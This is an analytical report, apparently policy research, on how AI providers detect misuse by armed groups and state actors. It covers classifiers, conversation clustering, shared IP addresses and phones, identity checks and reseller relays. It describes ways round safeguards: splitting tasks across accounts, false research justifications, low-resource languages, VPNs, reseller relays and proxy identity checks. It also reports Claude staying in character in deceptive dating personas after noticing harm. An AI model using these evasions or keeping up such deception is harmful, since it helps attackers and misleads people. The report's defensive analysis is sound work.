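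Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system, due to begin rolling out in autumn 2026, that lets businesses keep the stored record of their traffic in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software still searches a rolling window of that traffic for serious misuse, including stolen credentials, but the flags can go to the customer without any Anthropic employee reviewing them. A bank's security team may well be the right people to notice stolen credentials, but they are less likely to recognise an insurgent, and Anthropic may never learn what they found.

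### Grouping similar conversations

Providers can also use stored conversations to find patterns across many users. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's tool for this, which is also called Clio. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar numbers, and a standard algorithm, k-means, groups them. A model then helps to arrange the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with "Writing assistance" and work down to a topic as narrow as help with a dark comedy. The analyst can also sort the groups by language or conversation length.

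Grouping similar conversations could reveal a kind of misuse that nobody had thought to build a classifier for. If hundreds of people suddenly asked how to extend the range of the same cheap drone, their questions might appear as a group even if no single question triggered a flag.

Clio's privacy protections make rare activity harder to find. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from the tool, explains that the model leaves identifying details out of its descriptions and that Clio discards groups with few chats or few users. It gives 50 chats as an example of the cut-off. A final model checks each remaining summary for personal details and grades it from 1 to 5. An armed group's AI unit might have five to 20 members who share a smaller number of accounts, so Clio could easily discard a group made up only of their conversations.

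Clio would probably not group the unit's conversations together anyway, because it sorts by subject. The question about jumping a trench would go with other motorcyclists' questions, and the question about losing 60 men might go with military history. The unit's questions are connected by the people asking them, and an investigator has to return to the accounts to see that.

### Where investigations begin

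Automated systems usually select the cases that human reviewers see. OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of a file with those of known harmful files. Trained staff then decide whether a flagged account has broken the rules, needs a more detailed investigation or can be set aside. Only a limited number of cases reach the detailed stage. Reviewers may also need local knowledge to recognise misuse. For example, a reviewer would need to know north-east Nigeria well to notice that a user's "delivery points" were all army posts.

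Threat intelligence teams can also search for misuse before an account is flagged. They compare an account's activity with normal patterns, check it against outside reports, and watch forums and messaging channels where people discuss misuse. Anthropic found its cases of weapons software development in Yemen, Russia and China through internal investigations into suspected weapons work, without waiting for an outside tip.

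A planned search changes the base rate. If investigators first narrowed the 10 million users in the invented example to 20,000 accounts that included 500 of the members, the same classifier would correctly flag 495 members and wrongly flag about 20 other people, so 96 per cent of its flags would be right. The search would miss the other 500 members. The result depends on how investigators choose the 20,000 accounts, and missile guidance code is a much better starting point than questions about vehicle repair.

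After narrowing a search, providers still have to determine what people are doing. Anthropic recently examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

One of Anthropic's biological cases began with a single blocked request in May 2026. A user wanted help with a grant application for research that would alter how the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe joint pain, spreads and escapes the immune system. The classifier blocked the exchanges. Because the application also named a military research institute, Anthropic investigated further and found a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in countries where the company does not offer Claude. The case is a strong argument for following up refusals, because Anthropic would have missed the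 platform if it had stopped at the block.

Other investigations begin with a lead from outside the company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably based in or near the Cambodian town of Poipet, that ran investment, romance and gambling frauds and impersonated police officers. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. The scammers used ChatGPT to translate messages, write as invented people and draft staff announcements. Many legitimate businesses also want help with translation and staff announcements. WhatsApp could have received complaints from victims, although OpenAI does not say what the lead contained. With the lead, OpenAI could connect the accounts, and it found records of workers' debts and conversations about escape attempts.

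A lead like this is valuable because it comes from a different source of evidence, so it is about as close to an independent signal as a provider is likely to get. But it depends on someone else noticing the misuse first and being able to identify particular accounts. Juelich's interviews identified which chatbots Boko Haram used, but OpenAI cannot search its records for a description such as "a commander near Lake Chad". An email address still logged in on a captured laptop would be a much better lead.

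## How much does a conversation reveal about its purpose?

A provider with no outside lead has only the conversation to judge a user's intent by, and users with very different purposes can write the same words.

### The same question from different people

Farmers, traders and insurgents all ride motorcycles in north-east Nigeria. If a mechanic and a fighter type the same question about a slipping clutch, even a good classifier has to give both the same score if it scores only the text. A question about reading contour lines could come from a herder, an aid convoy driver or someone choosing an ambush site. If someone asks how to treat a gunshot wound, a provider may not want to refuse even if it knows that a fighter is asking, since the laws of war protect the wounded on every side.

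Expert work raises the same problem. Anthropic describes a researcher who used Claude to build an atlas of venom toxins. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the atlas could also help someone design paralysing agents. Anthropic's biological classifier let most of the work through, as intended, because it is designed to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone cannot both permit the good uses of such research and prevent the bad ones, and it wants to limit the most advanced biological capabilities to trusted users. A motorcycle mechanic in Maiduguri is unlikely to have anyone to vouch for them in the way a university can vouch for a biologist.

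Sometimes even the person typing does not know the purpose of a conversation. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of employees believed they were doing basic or defensive research. An ISWAP technician who types a commander's question may also know little about the plan behind it.

### Work divided into harmless parts

A user can split a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spyware. Its safeguards performed less consistently when the user later spread the work over smaller sessions. A weapons-engineering cell in Yemen also divided its work between sessions.

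If someone splits a harmful task into parts and sends them all through one account, the provider can put them back together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) examines what happens when the parts come through accounts that the provider cannot connect. For example, three accounts might each ask for one part of a harmful program. They might belong to three strangers who want the parts for unrelated work, or to one person who combines the answers outside the provider's system. If the provider receives the same messages in the same order either way, any rule based on those messages must make the same decisions in both cases. A better classifier would not help, because nothing in the provider's data shows who ends up with all the answers.

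The provider may still be able to detect attackers if they use new accounts while ordinary customers who ask for those parts keep using their existing ones, because a new account is then a warning sign. This stops working if ordinary customers also use new accounts, or if attackers can keep trying and learn from what the provider blocks.

*TwinGate* (2026) proposes a defence that searches mixed traffic for related requests, whichever accounts they come from. Sun and colleagues included an adaptation of it in their tests, which used 91 software tasks that models refuse when asked for them outright. They allowed each defence to block at most 1 per cent of harmless requests for the same parts and 0.5 per cent of unrelated traffic. No defence reliably stopped the attacks within these limits. On kinds of task new to the defences, at least 99 per cent of attacks succeeded at the first attempt.

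This is close to a worst case because the researchers assume an attacker can always open another account that the provider cannot link to the others. Boko Haram's operators probably left some links between their accounts by using the same few laptops.

### False reasons and the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

A user can easily give a false reason that would make a request acceptable if it were true, and the provider usually can't check it. But many doctors, journalists and researchers explain themselves honestly, and a provider that ignored all explanations would serve them badly.

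Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) gives figures for how much a stated reason matters. It announced the first results of the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark on 1 July. Adam Hadley, who directs the benchmark, describes it more fully in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026). The testers tried 27 models, 23 of them open-weight and four closed (available only through the developer's own service).

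The announcement refers to almost 2,500 prompts, but Hadley refers to almost 2,500 graded responses. Hadley's version is more plausible, since putting 2,500 prompts to each of 27 models would have produced 67,500 responses. Hadley's figure works out to a little over 90 prompts per model. The prompts covered 26 of the roughly 150 types of misuse that the organisation had listed. All were in English, and the testers asked each model one question at a time, with no follow-up.

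The testers gave each request a harmful purpose, no particular purpose or a research purpose. When they changed the purpose from harmful to research and left the technical content alone, the models complied with 42 per cent of requests, up from 17 per cent. This shows that a model's answer depends heavily on a claim it cannot verify. Because the test contained no requests from genuine researchers, it could not measure how often models should have believed the claim, and a model that refused everything would have got a perfect score.

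To judge uplift, the testers had an AI agent run equivalent web searches to gather what a competent person could have found in a similar time, then graded how much the model's answer added. About a third of responses gave usable help beyond the search results. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public information, and nine gave detailed, technically accurate instructions.

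Models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security (keeping an operation hidden), planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. Refusal training seems to have concentrated on explosives, while much of what former Boko Haram members described was tactics and repairs.

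The models fully refused 57 per cent of requests. In another 15 per cent of responses, the model first refused but then supplied the content. The 57 per cent figure includes two open-weight models whose safeguards third parties had removed, and these complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. If every model received the same number of prompts, the other 25 fully refused about 61 per cent.

CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that three in five of more than 130 models failed a larger round of tests in October. A model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. According to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026), Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model scored 97 with its safeguards and about three without them. Every model without safeguards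 failed, so the overall failure rate depends partly on how many such models the testers included.

### Refusal and detection

Tech Against Terrorism warns that "a refusal rate is not a safety rating". The refusal rate also doesn't measure detection, because the benchmark graded replies, and a reply does not show whether the provider flagged the account.

The responses that began with a refusal and then gave the answer are bad for safety but could be quite useful for detection. The model had identified the request as harmful, so a classifier could have flagged the reply. When a fighter asks about a clutch, the model answers without refusing, and neither the question nor the reply gives a classifier any reason to flag the conversation.

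The benchmark suggests how much harmful help would get through if a provider relied on refusals alone. It may also point to a weakness in classifiers, though it did not test for this. Anthropic's classifiers are mostly Claude models, and a false explanation could mislead a classifier built from a language model in the same way as it misleads the model that answers.

### Hausa, Burmese and other languages

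Much of the published evidence on how safeguards perform in the languages of conflict regions concerns models that anyone can download. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested dedicated safety classifiers in ten African languages in *AfriGuard*, including Hausa and two languages of Ethiopia, Amharic and Oromo. They built harmless and harmful prompts around the same local situation, so a classifier could not succeed by recognising the subject alone. Nearly half of the classifiers scored 53.1 per cent or less on F1, a measure that combines how much harmful material a classifier catches with how often its flags are right. About half of the prompts were harmful, so random guessing would score roughly 50 per cent.

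General-purpose language models did better at the same task. But an AI model wrote the prompts in English, software translated them, and native speakers corrected the translations. Someone typing quickly on a phone in Maiduguri might mix Hausa with English or use slang, which could be even harder to classify.

*SEA-Guard* (2026) compares how well classifiers recognise harmful replies in English and seven Asian languages, including Burmese, the main language of Myanmar. A false alarm here is a harmless reply that a classifier flagged.

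| Classifier | F1 in English | F1 in Burmese | False alarms in English | False alarms in Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3 8B | 79.5 | 56.6 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 64.6 | 41.5 | 8.6% | 4.6% |
| LlamaGuard-3 1B | 73.9 | 23.8 | 14.3% | 10.9% |
| Google Model Armor | 47.8 | 29.2 | 8.3% | 12.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 42.2 | 3.1 | 2.0% | 0.0% |

LlamaGuard-3 8B raised false alarms equally often in both languages, so its lower score in Burmese comes from missing more harmful replies. ShieldGemma 2B flagged almost nothing in Burmese, so a provider that looked only at complaints from wrongly flagged customers might think the model was working perfectly. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tested 20 safety models and also found Burmese and Tamil the hardest of the Southeast Asian languages it covered.

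Studies of refusals are harder to interpret. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90 per cent of harmful prompts in English and about 40 per cent in Hausa. Each language had only 14 prompts, so the Hausa figure means five or six refusals. Part of the drop may have come from differences in wording, because the English prompts were blunt while the Hausa ones had a cultural or fictional setting. Faruna also counted refusals largely by searching for English phrases, and so could have counted a longer refusal written in Hausa as help.

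*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that three models never refused a harmful prompt in Yoruba, a language of south-west Nigeria, and that GPT-4o Mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model with no extra safety training was recorded as refusing all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa because it could barely write the language and the test counted its failure to answer as a refusal. Of those refusals, 96.2 per cent were of low quality, and the model was also unhelpful on 74.4 per cent of harmless prompts.

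A model like that would be of little use to an armed group. The worrying case is a model that writes Hausa well enough to help, paired with a classifier that understands Hausa poorly. A model can understand a language well and still be safe. In the Yoruba study, Gemini 2.0 Flash understood the prompts and seldom gave harmful help. Azime and colleagues also trained small classifiers for African languages that were competitive with models up to 30 times larger, so providers could improve detection in these languages fairly cheaply.

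None of these studies covers Kanuri. An investigator could also learn little from a single score for Arabic about messages in Yemeni or Sudanese dialect, which can differ considerably from standard written Arabic. These gaps may matter less for a group like ISWAP than for people typing alone, because the group's trained operators could work in English, Nigeria's official language.

### What users give away

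People who use a model for long projects tend to explain what they are doing, because the model needs context to give a useful answer. Anthropic describes a buyer in Russia who asked Claude for help with price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, all "individually mundane". The buyer claimed that one purchase was for civilian biomedical work, but also had Claude write briefings for a director that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

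Files and settings can be just as revealing. Another user, in China, built software to model radar jamming and the suppression of air defences, which could have been an academic simulation. Partway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases and a command bunker. A scientist redesigning toxins wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague. The reports also showed that the work was part of a national research programme.

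How much users reveal depends on the help they want. A fighter can get good advice on repairing a clutch without mentioning the war, but a commander who asks why an attack failed has to describe the attack, or the answer will be too general to use. A provider is therefore more likely to recognise misuse in requests about planning than in requests about repairs, even if a repair matters more to the next raid.

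These examples come from users whom Anthropic caught, so they probably make users look more careless than they are. The company notes that users who are openly malicious are often unsophisticated, and that more capable ones keep their requests plausible.

### Judging the whole history

Many weak clues can add up to strong evidence. Suppose that on the hypothetical service where one user in 10,000 belongs to an armed group, members are twice as likely as other users to send a certain kind of message. One such message raises the chance that its sender is a member to only about one in 5,000, so no sensible provider would act on it alone.

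If the messages are independent clues, each new one doubles the odds. After *n* messages, the odds are:

(1 ÷ 9,999) × 2ⁿ

After 14 messages, the odds of membership are about 1.6 to one, or a 62 per cent chance, although no single message would have justified a flag.

But the messages are seldom independent. Someone who asks one question about motorcycles is likely to ask another, so the later questions add little evidence. If the 14 messages amount to only four independent clues, the chance is about one in 600. A provider should therefore give more weight to an unusual combination of subjects than to many questions about the same one.

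A user's history can also clear them of suspicion. For example, the drone question would look innocent after a week of questions about parcel prices. *TwinGate* cites earlier research in which systems that judged one prompt at a time flagged too many complicated but lawful projects.

Anthropic summarised the activity of each of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the most dangerous users stood out by how they orchestrated their work, not by technical skill. How a user orchestrates their work is difficult to see in a single message.

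Showing a monitor more of the conversation may not help on its own. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes a study in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors that just saw more history missed the task, and only one that kept track of growing suspicion caught it.

Judging histories also takes more computing power. If a monitor rereads the whole history each time a user writes, 100 messages require 5,050 readings, compared with 100 if it reads each message once. Summaries reduce the computation but lose detail. The provider could instead check histories once a day, but by then the user would already have the answers.

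The loss of privacy is harder to reduce. A provider has to store users' histories to judge them, and those histories can include a journalist's notes on sources or an aid agency's convoy plans. A thief or a government could obtain those records, and in a war zone that could get someone killed. Linking several accounts requires even more information about who is using them. Sun and colleagues note that stronger identity checks would help but would reduce users' access and privacy. People who have fled their homes without documents could be unable to pass such checks. Linking accounts wrongly also causes harm, because harmless requests from unrelated people can then look like parts of one dangerous project.

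## What do shared devices, VPNs and mobile networks hide?

To link two accounts, a provider compares details such as their network addresses, phones and payment cards. This works well for a woman in Denver who uses a chatbot on her own phone over home broadband and pays with her own card. Her address serves one household, a location database places it in roughly the right city, and nobody else regularly uses her phone. If the provider banned her and a new account appeared the next day with the same phone and address, it could be fairly sure who had opened it. The provider would learn much less from the same details about someone in Maiduguri.

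### One address for thousands of people

IPv4, the older and still very common system of internet addresses, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses. The largest blocks went to organisations in North America and Europe decades ago, so operators in countries that came online later have fewer addresses for more customers. Giotsas and Fayed trace the spread of carrier-grade NAT to this shortage in *One IP address, many users*.

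A mobile operator that uses carrier-grade NAT gives each phone a private address that works only inside the operator's network. When the phone contacts a chatbot, the operator replaces the private address with a public one, adds a port number for that connection, and records which phone is using it so that replies reach the right phone. The AI provider sees only the public address and the port. The operator could identify the phone if it had kept that record and the provider had logged the port and the exact time, but a Nigerian operator has no obvious reason to do that for an American company.

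Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, measured how common such sharing is using records from Akamai, a company whose servers deliver web pages and files for other companies worldwide. Their method needs only hourly request counts for each address. One household's traffic is irregular, but the combined traffic of many households rises and falls smoothly every day. They broke three weekdays of traffic from each address into repeating waves. They called an address "massively shared" if the strongest wave had a 24-hour cycle and the three strongest waves together accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation.

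To find out how many people that implies, they combined traffic from addresses that each served a single subscriber. On one American network, the combined traffic passed the test consistently once it came from about 75 addresses, and on other networks it took between 45 and 160. An address that passes therefore probably serves at least 50 to 100 subscribers, and could serve thousands.

In Nigeria, 83 per cent of IPv4 traffic came from massively shared addresses, compared with 97 per cent in Somalia and 29 per cent in Europe. Mobile traffic made up 92 per cent of Nigeria's traffic from shared addresses. In Mali, all mobile traffic came from such addresses. These are national figures for traffic to Akamai's customers, so they do not measure chatbot use in Borno, the state around Maiduguri. They are more likely too low than too high, because the researchers designed the test to miss some shared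 addresses rather than mislabel ordinary ones.

A newer system, IPv6, has enough addresses for every household to have its own. Worldwide, about half of the massively shared traffic came from addresses whose users also had IPv6, but in Africa the figure was below 20 per cent. Massively shared addresses' portion of global IPv4 traffic rose from 36 per cent in January 2024 to 45 per cent in October 2025.

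### Where the user appears to be

Location databases usually identify the right country, and the one Hsu and colleagues used has a claimed accuracy of 99 per cent at that level. But mobile traffic from Maiduguri may reach the wider internet through equipment in Lagos, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The database may then place a fighter in Maiduguri and a student in Lagos in the same city.

Satellite internet can make a user appear to be in the wrong country. A dish sends traffic to a satellite, which relays it to a ground station that may be across a border. The user's public IP address may then belong to the country where the station is. People can also buy a dish in one country and carry it into another. Someone in Sudan, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, could therefore appear to be in Chad, where it does, without trying to hide their location. If the dish serves a café or a clinic,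 everyone using it would appear to be in Chad.

VPN users also share an address with many others, but they choose to use the VPN and can usually choose the country of its exit server. Providers can often recognise these servers. Giotsas and Fayed, of the internet company Cloudflare, trained a classifier to distinguish between carrier-grade NAT, VPNs or similar services, and addresses with a single subscriber. It was right about 98 per cent of the time, and it most often erred by mistaking VPN addresses for carrier-grade NAT. A provider with a similar tool could tell that someone was using a VPN, but not where they were or why they were using it.

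Some users rent a server in a data centre and connect through that instead. The Russian freelancers whose drone-swarm software Anthropic investigated used commercial servers to get round its ban on users in Russia. A rented server can hide the user's country just as well as a VPN, but if one team has the server to itself, two accounts that connect through it very probably belong together. A shared exit server from a popular VPN is much weaker evidence of a link. Anthropic found that two of three Chinese operations that monitored critics of the government used the same commercial exit server, but that alone might mean only that both had chosen the same popular service.

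When an IP address doesn't show where a user comes from, a provider can still look for clues in the conversation. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that connected through VPNs. OpenAI judged that both probably came from China, partly because the users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for help with work reports. Users in one group also used terms typical of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for. Simplified Chinese points fairly strongly to one country, whereas Hausa would be weaker evidence of origin because it has millions of speakers in both Nigeria and Niger, and neither language is enough to identify an armed group.

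### Phones, numbers, cards and hours

Even without a stable identifier, a provider can try to recognise a phone by its device fingerprint, a combination of details such as the model, software version, screen size and language settings. That combination may be rare in Denver, but it will be much less distinctive in a town where many people own the same few cheap models and keep the default settings.

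When a phone is resold and an identifier survives the sale, the buyer inherits the seller's history, possibly including a ban. If no identifier survives, the provider cannot tell that both people used the same phone.

*The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025*, a report by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, estimates that 710 million people go online with a phone that isn't theirs, about one in eight mobile internet users. The other 4.7 billion use their own device. Only 25 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa use mobile internet on their own device, compared with 81 per cent in North America. This difference does not measure sharing, because most of the other people in sub-Saharan Africa are not online at all.

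Women are especially likely to borrow phones. In Pakistan, 28 per cent of women who use mobile internet do so only on someone else's phone, compared with 4 per cent of men, according to the newspaper Business Recorder. TelecomLead's *GSMA Report* describes a similar gap in India and Ethiopia, although most users there have their own phones. ITWeb reports that only 34 per cent of women in sub-Saharan Africa own a smartphone. GSMA's *Closing the digital divide for refugee women means understanding their full experience*, which discusses two refugee camps in Jordan, notes that refugee women often depend on a household phone, a borrowed device or a male relative's smartphone. National averages don't measure how many people share a phone in Borno or Sanaa, but sharing is probably common wherever families have fled with few belongings.

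A phone number may not identify the user to an AI provider, even though many countries, including Nigeria, require people to register their SIM cards. The mobile operator holds the register, and a SIM may be in the name of a relative or a market trader. The provider may not even have a number. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, the company no longer requires one to open an account or use ChatGPT, only to create a first API key.

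Where OpenAI does check a phone number, one number can verify up to three accounts, according to OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number*. OpenAI removes a number 30 days after a user permanently deletes a consumer account, unless it had disabled the account for breaking its rules. The number from a banned account therefore seems to stay on record, which could help OpenAI recognise the user later. It could also cause trouble for whoever gets the number next, because mobile operators reassign numbers that people stop using.

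A bank card normally identifies the person in Denver, but a fighter may have a free account or a subscription that someone abroad pays for. Providers can sometimes link accounts without a card. The Iranian user who split his spyware project into small sessions had free accounts in 16 separate one-person organisations, and Anthropic connected them, although it does not explain how.

The hours when an account is active can suggest the user's time zone and working day, and the provider can record them even when the user is behind carrier-grade NAT. But Maiduguri has the same time as Lagos all year and as Berlin in winter, so in winter the hours could not show that someone who seemed to be in Germany was really in Nigeria. Power cuts and patchy coverage also affect when people can connect. If several people share an account, its busy hours may reflect who had the phone that day.

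### A banned user and a familiar address

Suppose a provider bans an account, and within a week somebody opens a new one from the same address. Suppose also that the banned user has a 50 per cent chance of coming back through that address in that week, and that each other person behind it has a 1 per cent chance of opening an account. If *n* people share the address, the odds that the new account belongs to the banned user are:

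0.5 ÷ (0.01 × (*n* − 1))

If four people share the address, there is about a 94 per cent chance that a new account belongs to the banned user. If 2,000 people share it, the chance is about 2 per cent, because roughly 20 other people would be expected to open accounts from that address in the same week. The banned user is just as likely to have returned in the second case, but the provider cannot tell from the address which account is theirs.

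More signals can help link a new user to a banned one. If both have the same phone model, and only one in 20 of the other new users has it, the odds that they are the same person are multiplied by 20. If both also ask about the same unusual mixture of subjects, and only one in 50 of the others would, the odds are multiplied by another 50.

| What matches | Odds that it is the banned user | Chance |
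|---|---|---|
| Address shared by 4 people | 17 to 1 | 94% |
| Address shared by 2,000 people | 1 to 40 | 2% |
| The same address, and the phone model | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| The same address, the phone model and the subjects | 25 to 1 | 96% |

The numbers are invented, and the last two rows assume that the banned user would have kept the same phone and interests and that the two signals are independent. The results also depend on local conditions. If half of the other new users had that model of phone, a match would only double the odds, and the final figure would fall from 96 to 71 per cent. Nearly all of the increase in the odds would then come from the subjects of the conversation, so the provider would need to have kept the text.

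A matching device identifier would be even stronger evidence, because it narrows the search from everyone behind the address to everyone who uses the phone. But if a family of four shares the phone, the provider is back to the earlier case of four people, and 94 per cent is probably too high. If the family also shared the banned account, each of them now has a reason to open a new one. If each of the three who didn't break the rules has a 20 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that a new account belongs to the person who broke them falls to about 45 per cent.

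The lack of a matching IP address is also weak evidence that two accounts belong to different people. Mobile operators often move a phone from one public IP address to another, so a banned user may return the next morning at a new address without trying to avoid detection.

### Who else gets caught

If a provider blocked an address shared by 2,000 people to stop one banned user, it would also block the other 1,999. Cloudflare's data suggest that websites already make a milder version of this mistake. Giotsas and Fayed found that Cloudflare's customers limited the rate of requests from carrier-grade NAT addresses three times as often as from other addresses, even though automated programs accounted for a smaller share of their requests (an average of 7 per cent, compared with 13.1 per cent). The likely reason is that many people behind one address look like a single very busy user. The study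 covers websites in general, but an AI provider that set limits by address could easily make the same mistake.

People also use VPNs for ordinary reasons. An aid agency may send all its staff's traffic through a security service, so that a nurse in Yemen and an accountant in Geneva appear to share an IP address. Hsu and colleagues found that, for one such business service, more than 90 per cent of traffic came from massively shared addresses in every country where the service was widely used. Civilians turn to VPNs when a government blocks particular sites, as many Nigerians did when their government blocked Twitter in 2021. A VPN doesn't help in a complete shutdown, because there is no internet connection.

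In some countries, both using a VPN and going without one can be dangerous. Anthropic reports that a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The platform flags people who use VPNs or encryption, and it recognises speakers by voice across different SIM cards, presumably because its designer knew that a SIM card doesn't reliably identify who is talking. A Malian journalist who hides her traffic from this system has a good reason that an AI provider cannot see.

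Wrongly linking accounts can do more damage than blocking an address for a day, because banned users may lose their stored work and the ban may spread to everyone connected with them. Of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the Russian drone team, eight contained only ordinary freelance work. Anthropic defines disrupting an operation as banning every account it can link to the people behind it, so it probably banned those eight too. That is reasonable if the same few people owned all nine, but it would be unfair to a colleague who had only used the same rented server. On a shared family phone, the person who loses access could be a woman who has no other way to get online.

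### Asking for a passport

Identity checks seem an obvious remedy for shared phones and IP addresses, because a passport belongs to one person. Anthropic began checking some consumers' identities in April 2026, and the checks can include a live selfie, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. The company can require a check when it detects signs of possible abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail.

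Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires an original, undamaged, unexpired government-issued photo ID. It rules out photocopies, digital IDs and temporary paper IDs. People who run out of attempts can ask the company for help through a form.

OpenAI has similar requirements, but the consequences of failure can be milder. Under its *API Organization Verification*, someone who does not pass keeps any access they already had. The identity document must come from a supported country, each person can verify only one account or organisation, and staff cannot override the result. OpenAI may also ask users for identity documents to check that they are eligible for its services, and *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* allows no exceptions.

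People in conflict zones are unusually likely to fail such checks. Some have fled without their documents, and others have documents that may not be accepted. Many Nigerians prove their identity with a national identity number on a paper slip or in an app, but Anthropic's rules exclude the app and might exclude the slip. Cards from the United Nations refugee agency would also seem to fail, because the agency is not a government. In Yemen, two rival administrations issue documents, and a company that checks passports is poorly placed to decide between them.

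People who do have identity documents may be afraid to show them. Persona, which runs the identity checks for Anthropic, holds the images of the document and the user's face, and Anthropic says it shares them with no one else unless the law requires it. A journalist might believe this and still not want her real name attached to notes about her sources.

A supporter abroad can pass an identity check with his own valid passport and a selfie, then give his login to an armed group. The provider would correctly identify him but would not know who typed the questions afterwards. ISWAP already had contacts outside Nigeria who helped run its accounts, so it would not have had to organise itself differently to do this.

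Identity checks could still hinder such a group. If each person can verify only one account, a unit that wants ten verified accounts needs ten people willing to show their faces and documents, and it must find another person to replace each banned account. The provider could also give the police a real name, but only if it discovered the misuse by some other means.

Checking documents only after a classifier has flagged a user's conversations can greatly reduce the number of ordinary users banned. Take the hypothetical service described earlier, with 10 million users, 1,000 of them members of armed groups. Suppose that all the members and 10 per cent of ordinary users have VPNs, that 20 per cent of ordinary users lack acceptable documents, and that half of the members can get someone to pass the check for them. If the provider demanded documents from everyone with a VPN and banned those who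 failed, it would remove 500 members and about 200,000 ordinary users. If it checked only the VPN users its classifier had already flagged, it would remove 495 members and about 2,000 ordinary users. Members would make up a larger share of users in Borno than across the whole service, but so would people without acceptable documents.

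## What can a provider see through resellers and other intermediaries?

An intermediary is a person or service between the end user and the provider, such as a supporter who passes an identity check and then gives his login to an armed group, or a company whose translation app sends its customers' text to Claude. The provider has account data only for the intermediary, so it has to learn about the end user from something else, usually the text sent to the model.

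The table compares four kinds of intermediary by how well the provider can still tell what someone asked, who asked it and what it was for.

| Intermediary | What did they ask? | Who asked? | What was it for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who types for someone else | Visible, in the typist's words | The account points to the typist | Visible only if the typist explains the task |
| A product built on the provider's API | Visible while the provider keeps the text | The provider knows the product's maker, and perhaps a code for the user | Sometimes visible, but the maker's instructions can disguise it |
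| An unauthorised reseller relay | Visible, mixed with other customers' text | The account points to the relay, often under a false name | Sometimes visible within a single conversation |
| A rival service that forwards its users' requests | Visible for the forwarded requests | The provider may trace the rival; only the text can identify the user | Sometimes visible, if the user uploads revealing files |

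### People who type for others

When an ISWAP technician typed a commander's question, the provider received the technician's version of it. If he translated it from Hausa or Kanuri into English, he made it easier to classify. He could also have left out whatever linked it to the war, perhaps to avoid a refusal or because he didn't think it mattered.

Typing for someone else is also ordinary. In a displacement camp near Maiduguri, a woman with a phone and good English might write her neighbours' letters to aid agencies, so her account would contain details of a dozen families' illnesses, debts and lost documents.

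### Products built on an API

When a company builds a product on an AI provider's API, the provider expects it to take over part of the job of keeping users within the rules, and not to pass its access on. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that providers' terms forbid customers from reselling their API keys, and that OpenAI may suspend accounts that resell access from countries it doesn't serve.

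The company can help the provider tell users apart without naming them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs both have an optional field for a code that stands for the end user, such as a scrambled version of an account number. If a translation app with 30,000 users fills in this field, the provider can see that the same person sent 40 worrying requests and ask the company to deal with that person. Otherwise, all the app's requests appear to come from one customer, and the provider may have to choose between tolerating the misuse and cutting off all 30,000 users.

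This arrangement depends on the company being honest and reasonably competent. A three-person start-up may have nobody who could recognise an insurgent, and sometimes the company itself is misusing the model. The Chinese studio that ran fake personas on dating apps gave Claude instructions that read like those of any companion app. Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these personas, which talked with at least 25,000 real people over two weeks in April 2026. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character.

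Anthropic also describes developer documents showing how the studio hid features from app-store reviewers, but does not explain how it got them. The most likely source is the studio's employees, who had their own Claude accounts and used Claude to build the apps. An armed group that had an app built for its members could expose itself in the same way if its programmer used the same provider's model for help.

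### Reseller relays

The operator of a reseller relay collects accounts or API keys and runs software that forwards each customer's request through one of them and passes back the answer. According to Anthropic, operators open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen bank cards, and also use keys stolen from legitimate customers.

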